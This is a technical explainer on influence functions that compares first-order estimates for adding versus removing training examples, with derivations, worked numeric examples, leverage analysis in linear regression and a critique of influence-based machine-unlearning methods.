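# Estimating the effect of adding training data with influence functions, and its relation to data removal

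## Adding and removing training data: the two questions

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would differ if its training data had been slightly different, without training it again. The idea comes from statistics, and since 2017 machine-learning researchers have used it to trace a model's behaviour back to the training examples behind it. Most of their work concerns removing examples, but reversing the sign of the formula gives an estimate for adding new ones. Whether the estimate for adding examples is as reliable as the one for removing them depends on how training works.

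### A model as a minimum

A model is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, written together as θ. For each training example i there is a loss ℓᵢ(θ), a number that is large when the model does badly on that example. Training means finding the parameters that make the total loss as small as possible:

θ̂ = the θ that minimises ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)

This is called empirical risk minimisation. Some authors minimise the average loss instead of the sum. The minimum is in the same place, but each example then has a weight of 1/n instead of 1, which can make formulas from different papers seem to disagree.

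For example, suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the model predicts the same number θ for every data point. The loss on data point yᵢ is half the squared error, ½(θ − yᵢ)². The total loss is smallest when θ is the average of the data, so θ̂ = 5.

The gradient of a loss is its slope with respect to the parameters. Here the slope for observation yᵢ is θ − yᵢ, so at θ = 5 the three gradients are 3, 1 and −4. The observation 9 has the largest gradient in magnitude, so it pulls hardest on the parameter. The three pulls cancel because the gradients must add up to zero at a minimum.

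The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as the parameters change. Each of the three losses has curvature 1, so H is the number 3. Where curvature is high, a single example cannot shift the parameter far. With p parameters, the gradient has p entries and the Hessian has p × p, so the Hessian grows quickly with the number of parameters. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 7,840 parameters, and its Hessian has about 61 million entries.

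Regularisation adds a penalty for large parameters to the total, usually (λ/2)‖θ‖², where λ sets its strength. With λ = 1, the minimum in the example moves from 5 to 15/4 = 3.75 and the curvature rises from 3 to 4. The penalty shrinks the parameter and, by raising the curvature, reduces the effect of individual examples.

A convex loss is bowl-shaped. A strictly convex loss has at most one lowest point, so training should end in the same place wherever it starts. Linear regression and logistic regression (a classifier that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability) have convex losses, and the penalty makes them strictly convex. Neural networks have non-convex losses with many valleys, and training usually stops before it reaches the bottom of any of them.

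### Without example i, or with example z

The removal question is what the model would have been without training example i. The answer is θ̂(−i), which minimises the total loss minus ℓᵢ. The addition question is what the model would be if a new example z were added to the training data. The answer is θ̂(+z), which minimises the total loss plus the loss on z.

Starting from the same model, removing an observation and adding a second copy of it can change the parameter by different amounts. In the small example, the parameter is the average of 2, 4 and 9, which is 5. Removing the 9 lowers it by 2, to 3, while adding a second 9 raises it by only 1, to 6.

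An influence function is a first-order estimate that extrapolates in a straight line from the fitted parameters, so it gives adding and removing the same data effects of equal size and opposite sign. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) calls the two formulations equivalent because the first-order approximation is symmetric. The approximation is symmetric, but the actual effects of retraining need not be, and when they are not, the estimate cannot be right about both.

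Addition is also more open-ended, because a new example can be anything, while removal is limited to the n examples the model was already trained to fit. Adding a fourth observation of 1,000 to the three observations raises the average to 253.75, and the existing data place no limit on how far a new observation can move it.

The two questions matter to different people. Removal matters to anyone who is asked to delete someone's data and wants a model that behaves as if the data had never been there, which is the aim of machine unlearning. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) lists unlearning and cross-validation among the applications of data attribution. Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates a model's error on unseen data by predicting each example from a model fitted without it, which takes n refits for n examples if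 done literally.

The other main use of removal is debugging. Koh and Liang used data on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Three of the 24 children under ten had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The fitted coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 input features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. Influence estimates for one misclassified child revealed it, because the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

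The addition question arises when data arrive after training or when someone has to decide which data to collect. In active learning, a developer has many unlabelled examples but can label only a few. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes the usual greedy approach, which is to label the example whose label is expected to help the model most. The developer therefore has to estimate an example's effect before knowing its label. *How to Achieve Higher Accuracy with Less Training Points?* (2025) starts from a second pool of training data and estimates how adding a subset of it would change a test prediction, because retraining on every subset is infeasible. Some methods for giving a range of plausible answers with a prediction also raise the addition question, since they require refitting the model with the test point included.

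Grosse and colleagues pose the addition question for language models of up to 52 billion parameters, asking how a model's behaviour would change if a given text sequence were added to the training set. But the sequences they score come from the pretraining corpus, and their purpose is to explain what the model already does.

Correcting a wrong label means removing the mislabeled example and adding it back with the right label. Koh and Liang treat it that way, moving weight from the old version of the example to the new one.

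### How removal became the usual framing

The statisticians who invented influence functions were thinking more about adding data than removing it. Robust statistics studies how well estimates hold up when some of the data are bad, and a natural test is to mix in a little contamination at some point and see how the estimate changes. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied essentially the first derivative of an estimator under such small changes. Jaeckel had developed a closely related tool, the infinitesimal jackknife, two years earlier. In statistics, influence still typically means the effect of adding weight, which is the opposite sign from the one Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) use, as they note in a footnote to *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*.

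The focus shifted to removal with regression diagnostics. In 1977 the statistician R. Dennis Cook proposed measuring how much a fitted regression changes when one observation is removed, to find observations worth checking. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace leave-one-out influence to Cook and Weisberg's 1982 book, which called it case deletion diagnostics. The two traditions were connected. Cook (1986) describes attempts to build a firm foundation for diagnostics based on reweighting cases, which rely on the influence curve. The datasets were tiny by present standards. Koh and Liang mention one from 1980 with 24 observations and 10 parameters, small enough for exact solutions to be practical.

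Koh and Liang brought the method into modern machine learning in 2017, largely by showing how to compute the estimate without explicitly forming the inverse Hessian. They framed the estimate as the effect of removing a training point, and later work has often kept that framing. Hammoudeh and Lowd say that the methods in their survey mostly take an "ablation perspective", where ablation means removing a part to see its effect. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, still introduce the method as an approximation to removing a training point, and Rubinstein and Hopkins define data attribution itself as predicting the change when a subset of the samples is removed. One exception is *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (2020), which treats adding and removing together, as a weight of plus or minus 1/n on one example, though its purpose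 is debugging.

### Retraining as the standard

The usual way to check an influence estimate is to retrain the model on the changed dataset and compare the results. A strictly convex loss has only one minimum, so if retraining reaches it, any difference is error in the estimate. Koh and Liang ran this check on a digit classifier trained on 55,000 images. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained the model with each one removed in turn. The predicted and actual changes in the loss matched closely.

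Retraining is an unreliable standard for neural networks. Two training runs on identical data produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. This variation can easily hide the effect of removing one example. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the number of retrained models needed to estimate a single example's effect grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving the error takes four times as many models.

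Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared the variance in a model's output due to the random seed with the variance due to the choice of training subset. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, the median ratio of seed variance to subset variance was 3.43, so the seed mattered more than the choice of subset. The median was lower for two language models, at 0.39 for GPT-2 and 0.19 for BERT. By their formula, at a ratio of 3.43 even a perfect estimator would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with the outputs of single retrained models, and about 0.77 if each output were averaged over five seeds. Some of the apparent error in influence estimates for neural networks therefore comes from random variation in the retrained models used to test them.

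Researchers also differ in what they count as retraining. For a small convolutional network, Koh and Liang removed a training image and then continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. This test is probably easier for the estimate to pass than retraining from scratch, since the model starts in the same region of the loss surface where the estimate was made.

### Three measures of accuracy

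Even with a clean standard, "accurate" can mean several things, and papers that report high accuracy are often not measuring the same one.

One measure is the distance between the estimated parameters and the retrained ones, which Rubinstein and Hopkins use to state their results. It suits unlearning, where the goal is to obtain the model that retraining would have produced. It is less informative about any particular prediction, because a gap in the parameters may not affect that prediction.

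That quantity is the target function, such as the loss on held-out data or the model's prediction for one patient. The second measure is the error in the predicted size of the target function's change. If the loss is estimated to rise by 0.2 but rises by 0.9 after retraining, the error is 0.7, regardless of how the parameters changed.

The third is rank correlation. Take many groups of training examples, estimate for each the group effect (the joint effect of removing all its members), retrain without each group, and check whether the two lists put the groups in the same order. Spearman's coefficient, the usual choice, is 1 when the orders agree completely. It ignores size, as three made-up groups show:

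| Group removed | Predicted rise in loss | Rise after retraining | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| C | 0.30 | 2.40 | 8 |

The predictions rank the three groups perfectly but get the size of every effect wrong, by a factor that varies between groups. Someone willing to tolerate a rise of 0.5 would conclude from them that any of the three groups could be removed, when only A can. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation uses the values as well as their order, but it hardly reveals these errors, since it is 0.97 for these figures. The Pearson correlation of 0.86 that Koh and Liang report for their convolutional network therefore doesn't establish that the predicted sizes are accurate either.

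Real data show the same pattern. Koh, Ang and colleagues built 1,700 groups of training examples for each of five datasets, each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. They then compared influence estimates with the results of retraining for regularised logistic regression. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99, but the absolute and relative errors could be quite large, and the estimates were usually too small.

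A ranking of training examples by estimated effect is enough for someone checking a dataset for wrong labels, because it shows which examples to check first. But deciding whether a batch of new data is worth its price requires knowing how large its effect would be.

The field has nonetheless settled on ranking. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score in *TRAK*, and Vary and colleagues describe it as a standard metric. Computing it involves drawing random training subsets of equal size and retraining a model on each. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' influence scores. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' outputs, averaged over test examples. Park and colleagues report that this takes 100 to 500 trained models. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*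 (2026) points out that any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions leaves a rank correlation unchanged, so the score cannot show whether predicted changes have the right magnitude.

The score is also limited for the addition question because every subset comes from the original training set, so the test includes no examples that are new to the original model.

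## The first-order formula for adding and removing an example

The estimates for adding and for removing an example come from one derivation. It gives a single example z an adjustable extra weight ε and tracks how the trained parameters move as ε moves away from zero. With the average loss, in which every training example has weight 1/n, the reweighted model is

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n)[ℓ₁(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)] + ε ℓ(z, θ)

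At ε = 0, θ(ε) is the trained model θ̂. If z is one of the training examples, ε = −1/n cancels its weight, and θ(−1/n) is the model retrained without it. If z is new, ε = 1/n gives it the same weight as every old example, and θ(1/n) is the model retrained with it. These relationships are exact, and the approximation comes from using the slope at ε = 0 to predict θ(1/n) or θ(−1/n).

### Deriving the shift

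Write R for the average loss, H for its Hessian at θ̂, and g for the gradient of the loss on z, also at θ̂. At the minimum of the reweighted loss the gradient is zero:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This holds for every ε, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to ε is zero too:

[∇²R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇²ℓ(z, θ(ε))] dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0

At ε = 0 the bracket reduces to H and the last term to g. The slope dθ/dε is therefore −H⁻¹g, and following it for a distance ε gives a shift of −εH⁻¹g. Putting in the two weights:

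adding z: θ(1/n) ≈ θ̂ − (1/n) H⁻¹g

removing z: θ(−1/n) ≈ θ̂ + (1/n) H⁻¹g

The gradient g points in the direction that most steeply increases the loss on z, so adding z moves the parameters in a direction that reduces that loss. The inverse Hessian lengthens the step in directions where the loss on the existing data has low curvature and shortens it where the curvature is high. If the loss is summed rather than averaged, the Hessian is n times larger, so the formula no longer needs the factor 1/n.

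*Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* follows this route. Koh and Liang reach the same formula by expanding the zero-gradient condition as a Taylor series and dropping the higher-order terms. Both derivations require the loss to have a second derivative and H to have an inverse. Koh and Liang tried the formula on a support vector machine, a classifier whose usual loss has no useful curvature because it consists of two straight lines meeting at a corner. The estimates were considerably too large. When they computed influence with a smooth curve in place of the corner, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

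In the example with the observations 2, 4 and 9, the average loss has curvature 1 and the loss on the 9 has gradient −4, so the formula predicts that the estimate rises by 4/3 when a second 9 is added and falls by 4/3 when the 9 is removed. Retraining shows that it rises by 1 and falls by 2. The exact estimate is 5 + 4ε/(1 + ε), which the formula approximates with the line 5 + 4ε. The missing denominator comes from the term ε∇²ℓ in the bracket, the curvature of the loss on z multiplied by ε, which is zero at ε = 0 but not at ε = 1/3 (adding) or ε = −1/3 (removing).

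### From parameters to a target function

Let f(θ) be the target function. A small shift in the parameters changes f by roughly the gradient of f times the shift, so by the chain rule

adding z changes f by about −(1/n) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ g

and removing z changes it by the same amount with a plus sign. If f is the loss on held-out data, a negative value means that the change helps.

This adds a second straight-line approximation to the first. Suppose the target is the loss on a held-out observation of 7, which is ½(5 − 7)² = 2 for the trained model. The formula predicts that adding a second 9 lowers the loss by 2.67, to −0.67, which is impossible for a squared error. Retraining with the second 9 lowers it by 1.5, to 0.5.

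Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the next term in the expansion of the target, which is half the squared shift times the target's curvature. Because the shift is squared, this term has the same sign for adding and removing, and here it is +0.89 in both cases. The estimate for adding the 9 becomes −1.78, against a true change of −1.5, and the estimate for removing it becomes +3.56, against a true change of +6. Flipping the sign of the whole refined estimate to get from removal to addition therefore gives this term the wrong sign.

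### The computation for a new example

The new example enters the formula only through its gradient at the old parameters. The computational requirements below are order-of-magnitude estimates for n training examples and p parameters.

| Step | With the full Hessian | With Hessian-vector products |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient g of the new example at θ̂ | p | p |
| Product H⁻¹g | np² + p³ | np per iteration |
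| Step: divide by n, subtract from θ̂ | p | p |
| Effect on a target: multiply the step by ∇f | p | p |

The second row accounts for nearly all the computation. A Hessian-vector product gives H times a vector without writing H out, and for one example it takes about as long as computing a gradient. Koh and Liang use these products in the conjugate gradient method, which finds H⁻¹g by repeatedly improving an estimate. It needs p iterations for an exact answer but usually far fewer for a good one. For their digit classifier, np² is about 3.4 trillion and np is about 430 million. They also tested a faster version that samples one training image per iteration. It was accurate after 50,000 iterations in total, fewer than the 55,000 images in the training set.

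When there are thousands of candidates, it is faster to compute H⁻¹∇f first. It depends only on the target, so one solve serves every candidate, and each candidate then needs only a gradient and a dot product. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses influence estimates to choose which newly collected demonstrations to add to a robot's training data. It defines an "add-one-in" influence with weight +1/n alongside the usual leave-one-out influence with weight −1/n, and excludes the new example from H.

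### Where flipping the sign is not enough

Each new example should have a weight of 1/n in the formula, even though retraining on k new examples usually means minimising an average over n + k. Multiplying a whole loss by a constant does not move its minimum, so only a new example's weight relative to an old one matters, and H is an average in which each old example has weight 1/n. Using 1/(n + k) instead halves the estimate when there are as many new examples as old. The wrong weight does give the right answer when a second 9 is added to the average of 2, 4 and 9, since a weight of 1/4 predicts a shift of exactly 1. This is a coincidence of a one-parameter model in which every example has the same curvature, so the error in the weight offsets the curvature the formula ignores.

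The gradient used in the formula depends on how the regulariser is scaled. If the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² is part of the average loss, its total weight in the summed loss is nλ, which grows with each added example. Adding an example then also adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖², so the formula uses g + λθ̂ instead of g. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, scale the penalty this way and include the extra term, which becomes mλθ̂ when they remove m examples. Koh and Liang get the same effect by including the penalty in each example's loss. But Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, add a fixed penalty to the summed loss, so there is no extra term.

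Whether the total penalty stays fixed or grows with the data affects both the retrained estimate and the first-order approximation. With a total penalty weight of 1, the three observations give θ̂ = 3.75. After adding a second 9, retraining gives 4.8 if the total penalty stays at 1, but 4.5 if it grows in proportion to the data, to 4/3. The true shifts are therefore 1.05 and 0.75, and the first-order estimates are 1.31 and 1.00. Using the fixed-penalty formula for a model whose penalty grows would predict a shift of 1.31 instead of 0.75. Part of that error comes from the linear approximation, and the rest comes from using the wrong formula.

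This mistake can't be detected from a ranking of candidates. The term λθ̂ is the same for every candidate, so leaving it out shifts all their estimated effects on a given target by the same amount and keeps their order. The same is true for groups of equal size, which the linear datamodeling score uses. A simple check is to add a second copy of the entire training set. If the penalty is part of the average loss, the model should not change, and the estimate that includes λθ̂ correctly predicts no change.

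Adding a new example also differs from adding a second copy of an old one. H already contains the curvature of the old example, which limits how large the estimate can get. Suppose that one feature is zero throughout the training data of a linear regression, so that only a total penalty of 0.1 holds its coefficient at zero. The new example has a value of 1 for this feature, 0 for all the others, and a target of 1. Its gradient for that coefficient is −1 and the old curvature is 0.1, so the formula predicts that the coefficient will rise to 10. Retraining moves it to only 0.91, because the new example adds a curvature of 1. If the training data had already contained one such example, the coefficient would have started at 0.91. The formula would then predict a rise of 0.083 from a second copy, less than twice the 0.043 that retraining would give. The size of the error depends on the example's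 leverage, which is high in directions where the old data contain little information. Adding the new example's curvature to H turns the estimate into a Newton step.

Correcting a label is the easiest case. It amounts to one removal and one addition, and the estimated shift is −(1/n)H⁻¹(g_new − g_old), where g_new is the gradient for the corrected example and g_old is the gradient for the original. (Koh and Liang's paper has a sign error in the approximation just below its equation for a modified input, which begins with −1/n but should begin with +1/n.) The number of examples stays the same, so neither the average nor the penalty needs adjusting. In linear regression the curvature depends only on the inputs, so the correction leaves it unchanged and the estimate is exact. If the 9 should have been a 6, the gradients at θ = 5 are −1 for the 6 and −4 for the 9, and the formula predicts a shift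 of −1, which matches the new average of 4. In logistic regression an example's curvature at given parameters is also the same for both labels, and the only error comes from curvature changing as the parameters move. Changing an example's inputs generally changes the curvature as well.

Warnecke and colleagues apply the remove-and-add formula to whole groups of examples, for instance to overwrite a credit card number that appears in many training texts. One version uses the inverse Hessian and took under 30 seconds for a recurrent network with 3.3 million parameters. The other replaces the inverse Hessian with a small constant τ, giving a plain gradient step. This needs much less computation, but the user has to calibrate τ against some measure of whether the unlearning worked, because the formula no longer determines the step size.

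### Unlearning by adding an opposite example

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) remove data using the formula for adding one example, which is Theorem V.1 in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*. In the proof, they multiply the old average loss by n/(n + 1) so that the new average can include the added example, which has weight 1/(n + 1). Dividing this weight by n/(n + 1) gives 1/n.

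They then look for a new example z₊ whose addition would have the same effect as removing an old example z₋. Setting the two formulas equal gives −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z₊) = H⁻¹∇ℓ(z₋), which holds if one gradient is the negative of the other. In the small example, the 9 has gradient −4, so the matching new example is a 1, which has gradient +4. The first-order estimate of the new average is 3.67 for both operations, but the actual average is 4 after adding the 1 and 3 after removing the 9. The retrained models can therefore differ noticeably even when the two estimates are equal.

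Constructing an opposite image would be slow, and Liu and colleagues never do it. Gradient descent on the imagined z₊ moves the parameters in the same direction as gradient ascent on the real z₋, so they simply take one ascent step:

θ̂ + η ∇ℓ(z₋, θ̂)

where η is a learning rate. The inverse Hessian has gone, but the theorem does not justify dropping it. It cancels when one compares the two effects with each other, yet it still sets the size and direction of each. Putting η in place of H⁻¹/n is a separate approximation, and a good one only if the loss curves about equally in all directions.

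Liu and colleagues warn that without the Hessian the model may "over-forget" the example and neglect the rest of the data. *How Hard Can It Be?*, a 2026 analysis of unlearning, helps explain why. It finds that the effect of a single gradient step on one example on the loss for another depends on the dot product of their gradients. If a retained example has a gradient similar to the forgotten example's, gradient ascent on the forgotten example raises the loss on both.

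Their remedy, which they call gradient correction, is to descend on the retained data in the same step:

θ̂ − η (sum of retained gradients − sum of forgotten gradients)

Under the paper's own assumptions, this cannot correct anything, because it only doubles the original ascent step. The paper assumes that θ̂ is a minimum, where all the training gradients sum to zero, so the retained gradients sum to minus the sum of the forgotten ones. Substituting this in gives θ̂ plus 2η times the sum of the forgotten gradients. In the small example, the retained gradients sum to 4 and the forgotten one is −4, so the corrected step is −8η, compared with −4η for plain ascent.

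The correction can help only if training stopped short of the minimum. In that case, it adds an ordinary descent step on the full dataset to the doubled ascent. This is probably what happened in the experiments, which used early stopping and a modified training loss. In separate tests of the components, ascent alone damaged test accuracy, and adding the correction improved accuracy considerably but made the forgetting less complete. Doubling the ascent step alone would be unlikely to have these effects.

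The last component is the modified loss, which penalises large gradients on individual examples during the original training, so that a later ascent step on any of them does less damage. A developer therefore cannot apply the full method, Influence Approximation Unlearning (IAU), as designed to a model already trained without this loss.

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues removed a random 5% of the training data from two image classifiers, LeNet5 and the larger ResNet18, on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN datasets. They compared the result with retraining by measuring the gap in test accuracy and the gap in the success rate of an attack that tries to tell whether the forgotten images had been in the training data.

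| Model and dataset | Retraining time | IAU time | Accuracy gap | Attack gap | Smallest attack gap among rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, CIFAR-10 | 414 s | 13 s | 1.31 | 5.21 | 2.27 |
| LeNet5, SVHN | 822 s | 10 s | 0.09 | 2.46 | 1.67 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 424 s | 19 s | 0.42 | 20.10 | 13.98 |
| ResNet18, SVHN | 575 s | 12 s | 0.74 | 3.10 | 4.26 |

IAU was 22 to 82 times faster than retraining and faster than all four rival methods every time. Its fidelity is less impressive. On the attack measure, it came closest to retraining in only one of the four settings, although Liu and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms its rivals. On their combined ranking, in which speed counts for a third, it came first outright once and tied for first once. It beat Fisher, a rival that approximates the Hessian, on the attack measure in all four settings, and Fisher took longer than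 retraining. So a crude step can do better than a poor approximation of the curvature, at least with a training loss designed to help it. None of the experiments adds an example and compares the outcome with retraining, so they do not test Theorem V.1 itself.

Other evidence on ascent is less encouraging. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, ran gradient ascent, with and without descent on the retained data, on CIFAR-10 classifiers and compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. Most settings either barely changed the model or broke it. For logistic regression with correlated data, they proved that combining ascent and descent can leave the model further from the retrained model than it was before unlearning.

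Part of the trouble is that pushing the loss on the removed images as high as possible overshoots. A model that never saw a random set of images should do about as well on them as on any other unseen images. Under a bound from Mavrothalassitis and colleagues, a model retrained without 2,500 randomly chosen images (5% of CIFAR-10) has less than a one in 100,000 chance that its accuracy on them differs from its test accuracy by five points or more. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) makes the same point using a parameter ρ for the amount of active ascent, where only ρ = 0 recovers retraining.

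Mavrothalassitis and colleagues exempt influence-function methods from this criticism because those methods are not designed to worsen performance on the forgotten data. IAU is derived from influence functions, but its update uses the gradient ascent and descent that they criticise. Taking only one step limits the damage, but it also makes the result depend heavily on the choice of η.

### Is memorising easier than forgetting?

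Liu and colleagues motivate their method with a finding from cognitive science that memorising is easier than forgetting. They cite a neuroimaging study of people which, according to UT Austin News' *Forgetting Uses More Brain Power Than Remembering* (2019), suggests that choosing to forget something may take more mental effort than trying to remember it. We can't infer from this how much computation it takes to update a model.

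The formulas don't support the claim either. Adding or removing an example takes a gradient and a product with the inverse Hessian. Liu and colleagues find that adding takes less computation because they compare removal using the inverse Hessian with addition using gradient descent. A plain gradient step takes the same amount of computation for either, and their own algorithm uses one for removal. Warnecke and colleagues had already presented both updates, with and without the inverse Hessian, in 2021, for removals and additions together.

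Ignoring curvature by leaving out the inverse Hessian takes less computation but can give an influence estimate the wrong sign. Koh and Liang compared estimates with and without the inverse Hessian for a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a given 7, and every image of a 1 appeared to hurt. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of any two images is never negative either. With the inverse Hessian, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful.

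### Earlier work on both directions

*Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, published by Cauwenberghs and Poggio in 2000, gives an exact method for both incremental learning, meaning learning from new examples as they arrive, and unlearning. Liu and colleagues also claim to be the first to establish a theoretical connection between the two, which is hard to sustain given this earlier work. In a support vector machine, each training example has a coefficient, which is zero for examples that do not affect the boundary. To add an example, Cauwenberghs and Poggio's algorithm raises its coefficient from zero in steps and adjusts the others so that the conditions for an optimal solution keep holding. Running the procedure backwards removes an example, which they call decremental "unlearning". They report that removing every example in turn, for leave-one-out testing, takes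 about as much time and memory as adding them all did, which also counts against the idea that forgetting is inherently harder.

Karasuyama and Takeuchi extended the method in 2009 to add some examples and remove others at the same time, as *Recursion-Free Online Multiple Incremental/Decremental Analysis Based on Ridge Support Vector Learning* (2016) describes. Liu and colleagues cite that 2009 paper, and another with "incremental and decremental" in its title, as examples of exact unlearning. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) also lists several papers of this kind in its references.

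These methods apply only to particular kinds of model, while Theorem V.1 covers any suitably smooth loss. But *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* gave the same general formula for both adding and removing an example in 2020, and Agia and colleagues gave it a month before Liu and colleagues did. Only the argument from an example with the opposite gradient to a step of gradient ascent seems to be new, and it holds only to first order.

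## Linear regression: the exact answer and the direction of the error

In linear regression, the exact effect of adding or removing an example is the first-order estimate multiplied by a factor that depends on the example's leverage. We can therefore calculate both the size and the direction of the estimate's error.

### The exact change

A linear regression predicts the target y of an example from its inputs x as xᵀθ, and its loss on that example is ½(y − xᵀθ)². The residual e = y − xᵀθ̂ is the amount by which the fitted model misses the target. The gradient of the loss is −xe, and its curvature is the matrix xxᵀ, which depends only on the inputs. Let H be the Hessian of the summed loss, so that no factor of 1/n appears. The first-order estimates are then

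adding: θ̂ + H⁻¹xe

removing: θ̂ − H⁻¹xe

Adding the example changes the Hessian to H + xxᵀ. The old gradients sum to zero at θ̂, so the gradient of the new total loss there is −xe. Because the new total loss is quadratic, one Newton step with the new Hessian reaches its minimum, and the exact shift is therefore (H + xxᵀ)⁻¹xe.

The Sherman–Morrison identity gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change, meaning the addition of a column vector times a row vector:

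(H + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹xxᵀH⁻¹/(1 + h), where h = xᵀH⁻¹x

The number h is the leverage. Multiplying both sides by x gives H⁻¹x − H⁻¹x · h/(1 + h), which simplifies to H⁻¹x/(1 + h). Removal subtracts xxᵀ instead, which turns the plus into a minus. The exact results are

adding: θ̂ + H⁻¹xe/(1 + h)

removing: θ̂ − H⁻¹xe/(1 − h)

In *Linear Model and Extensions*, Ding (2024) proves the removal formula and reverses it to get the addition formula. For the mean of 2, 4 and 9, each observation has leverage 1/3, and the first-order estimate is a rise of 4/3 from adding a second 9 or a fall of 4/3 from removing the 9. To get the exact change, we divide the estimate by one plus the leverage (4/3) for the addition, which gives a rise of 1, and by one minus the leverage (2/3) for the removal, which gives a fall of 2.

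Leverage, h, is never negative, so the first-order estimate overstates the effect of adding a point and understates the effect of removing one. In both cases the error is a fraction h of the true shift. The direction of the estimated shift is exactly right, and the estimated change in any single prediction is off by the same factor as the shift.

Both formulas are points on one curve. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (2023) derives the removal formula with an adjustable weight on the example. Written for an extra weight w, the shift is

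wH⁻¹xe/(1 + wh)

where w = 1 adds the example and w = −1 removes it. The curve flattens as w rises above zero and steepens as w falls below it. The influence function is the tangent at w = 0, so it overshoots on one side and falls short on the other.

The error can also be explained by where the gradient and the curvature come from. Adding the example shrinks its residual to e/(1 + h), and the exact shift is H⁻¹x times this new residual. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) uses a relation of this form for smooth convex losses, accurate up to a small remainder. The relation takes the gradient from the model fitted with the example and the Hessian from the data without it, for both addition and removal. An influence function instead takes both from the same model. For an addition, its gradient is too large because the model has not yet been fitted to the example.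 For a removal, its curvature is too high because it still includes the example.

### Why a new example can have any leverage

The leverage of a new example has no upper limit, but once the example is in the data its leverage is at most 1, because H then includes the example's curvature. By the Sherman–Morrison formula, a leverage of h before the example is added becomes h/(1 + h) afterwards, which is below 1 however large h is.

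| Leverage before adding | Addition estimate ÷ true shift | Leverage after adding | Removal estimate ÷ true shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Each row compares the same two models, one fitted without the example and one with it. The true shift is the same size whether the example is added or removed, and it is the geometric mean of the two estimates. In the earlier regression with a feature that was zero throughout the training data, the estimate for adding the new example was 10 and the true shift was 0.91. The estimate for removing that example is 0.083, so the estimate for adding is too large and the estimate for removing is too small, both by a factor of 11.

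For a regression with an intercept, Ding shows that leverage equals 1/n + D²/(n − 1), where D is the distance of the example's inputs from their average, measured relative to the spread of the data. The formula also holds for a new example if the average and spread come from the old data. With one input variable and 101 old examples, a new example ten standard deviations from the average has a leverage of about 1, so the estimate is about double the true shift. With 10,001 old examples, the same distance gives a leverage of about 0.01.

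The removal estimate fails at a leverage of 1. Suppose only one patient in a dataset has a certain disease, and the regression has a separate, unpenalized coefficient for that disease. The model fits that patient perfectly, so the residual and the estimated effect of removing the patient are both zero. But without the patient, nothing in the data determines the coefficient. Anyone using influence estimates to find the examples a model depends on would therefore miss this patient.

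### The mean of 100 numbers

Consider a dataset of 100 numbers, where 50 are +10 and 50 are −10. A model that predicts a single number for all of them predicts the mean, which is 0. Each number has leverage h = 1/100. Identical examples act as one example with a larger weight, so the formulas hold for k copies of +10 with k/100 in place of h. Adding k copies moves the mean to 10k/(100 + k), while the first-order estimate is 10k/100.

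| Change to the data | Estimated mean | Exact mean |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10 values of +10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Add 50 values of +10 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Add 100 values of +10 | 10 | 5 |
| Add 200 values of +10 | 20 | 6.67 |
| Remove 10 values of +10 | −1 | −1.11 |
| Remove 50 values of +10 | −5 | −10 |

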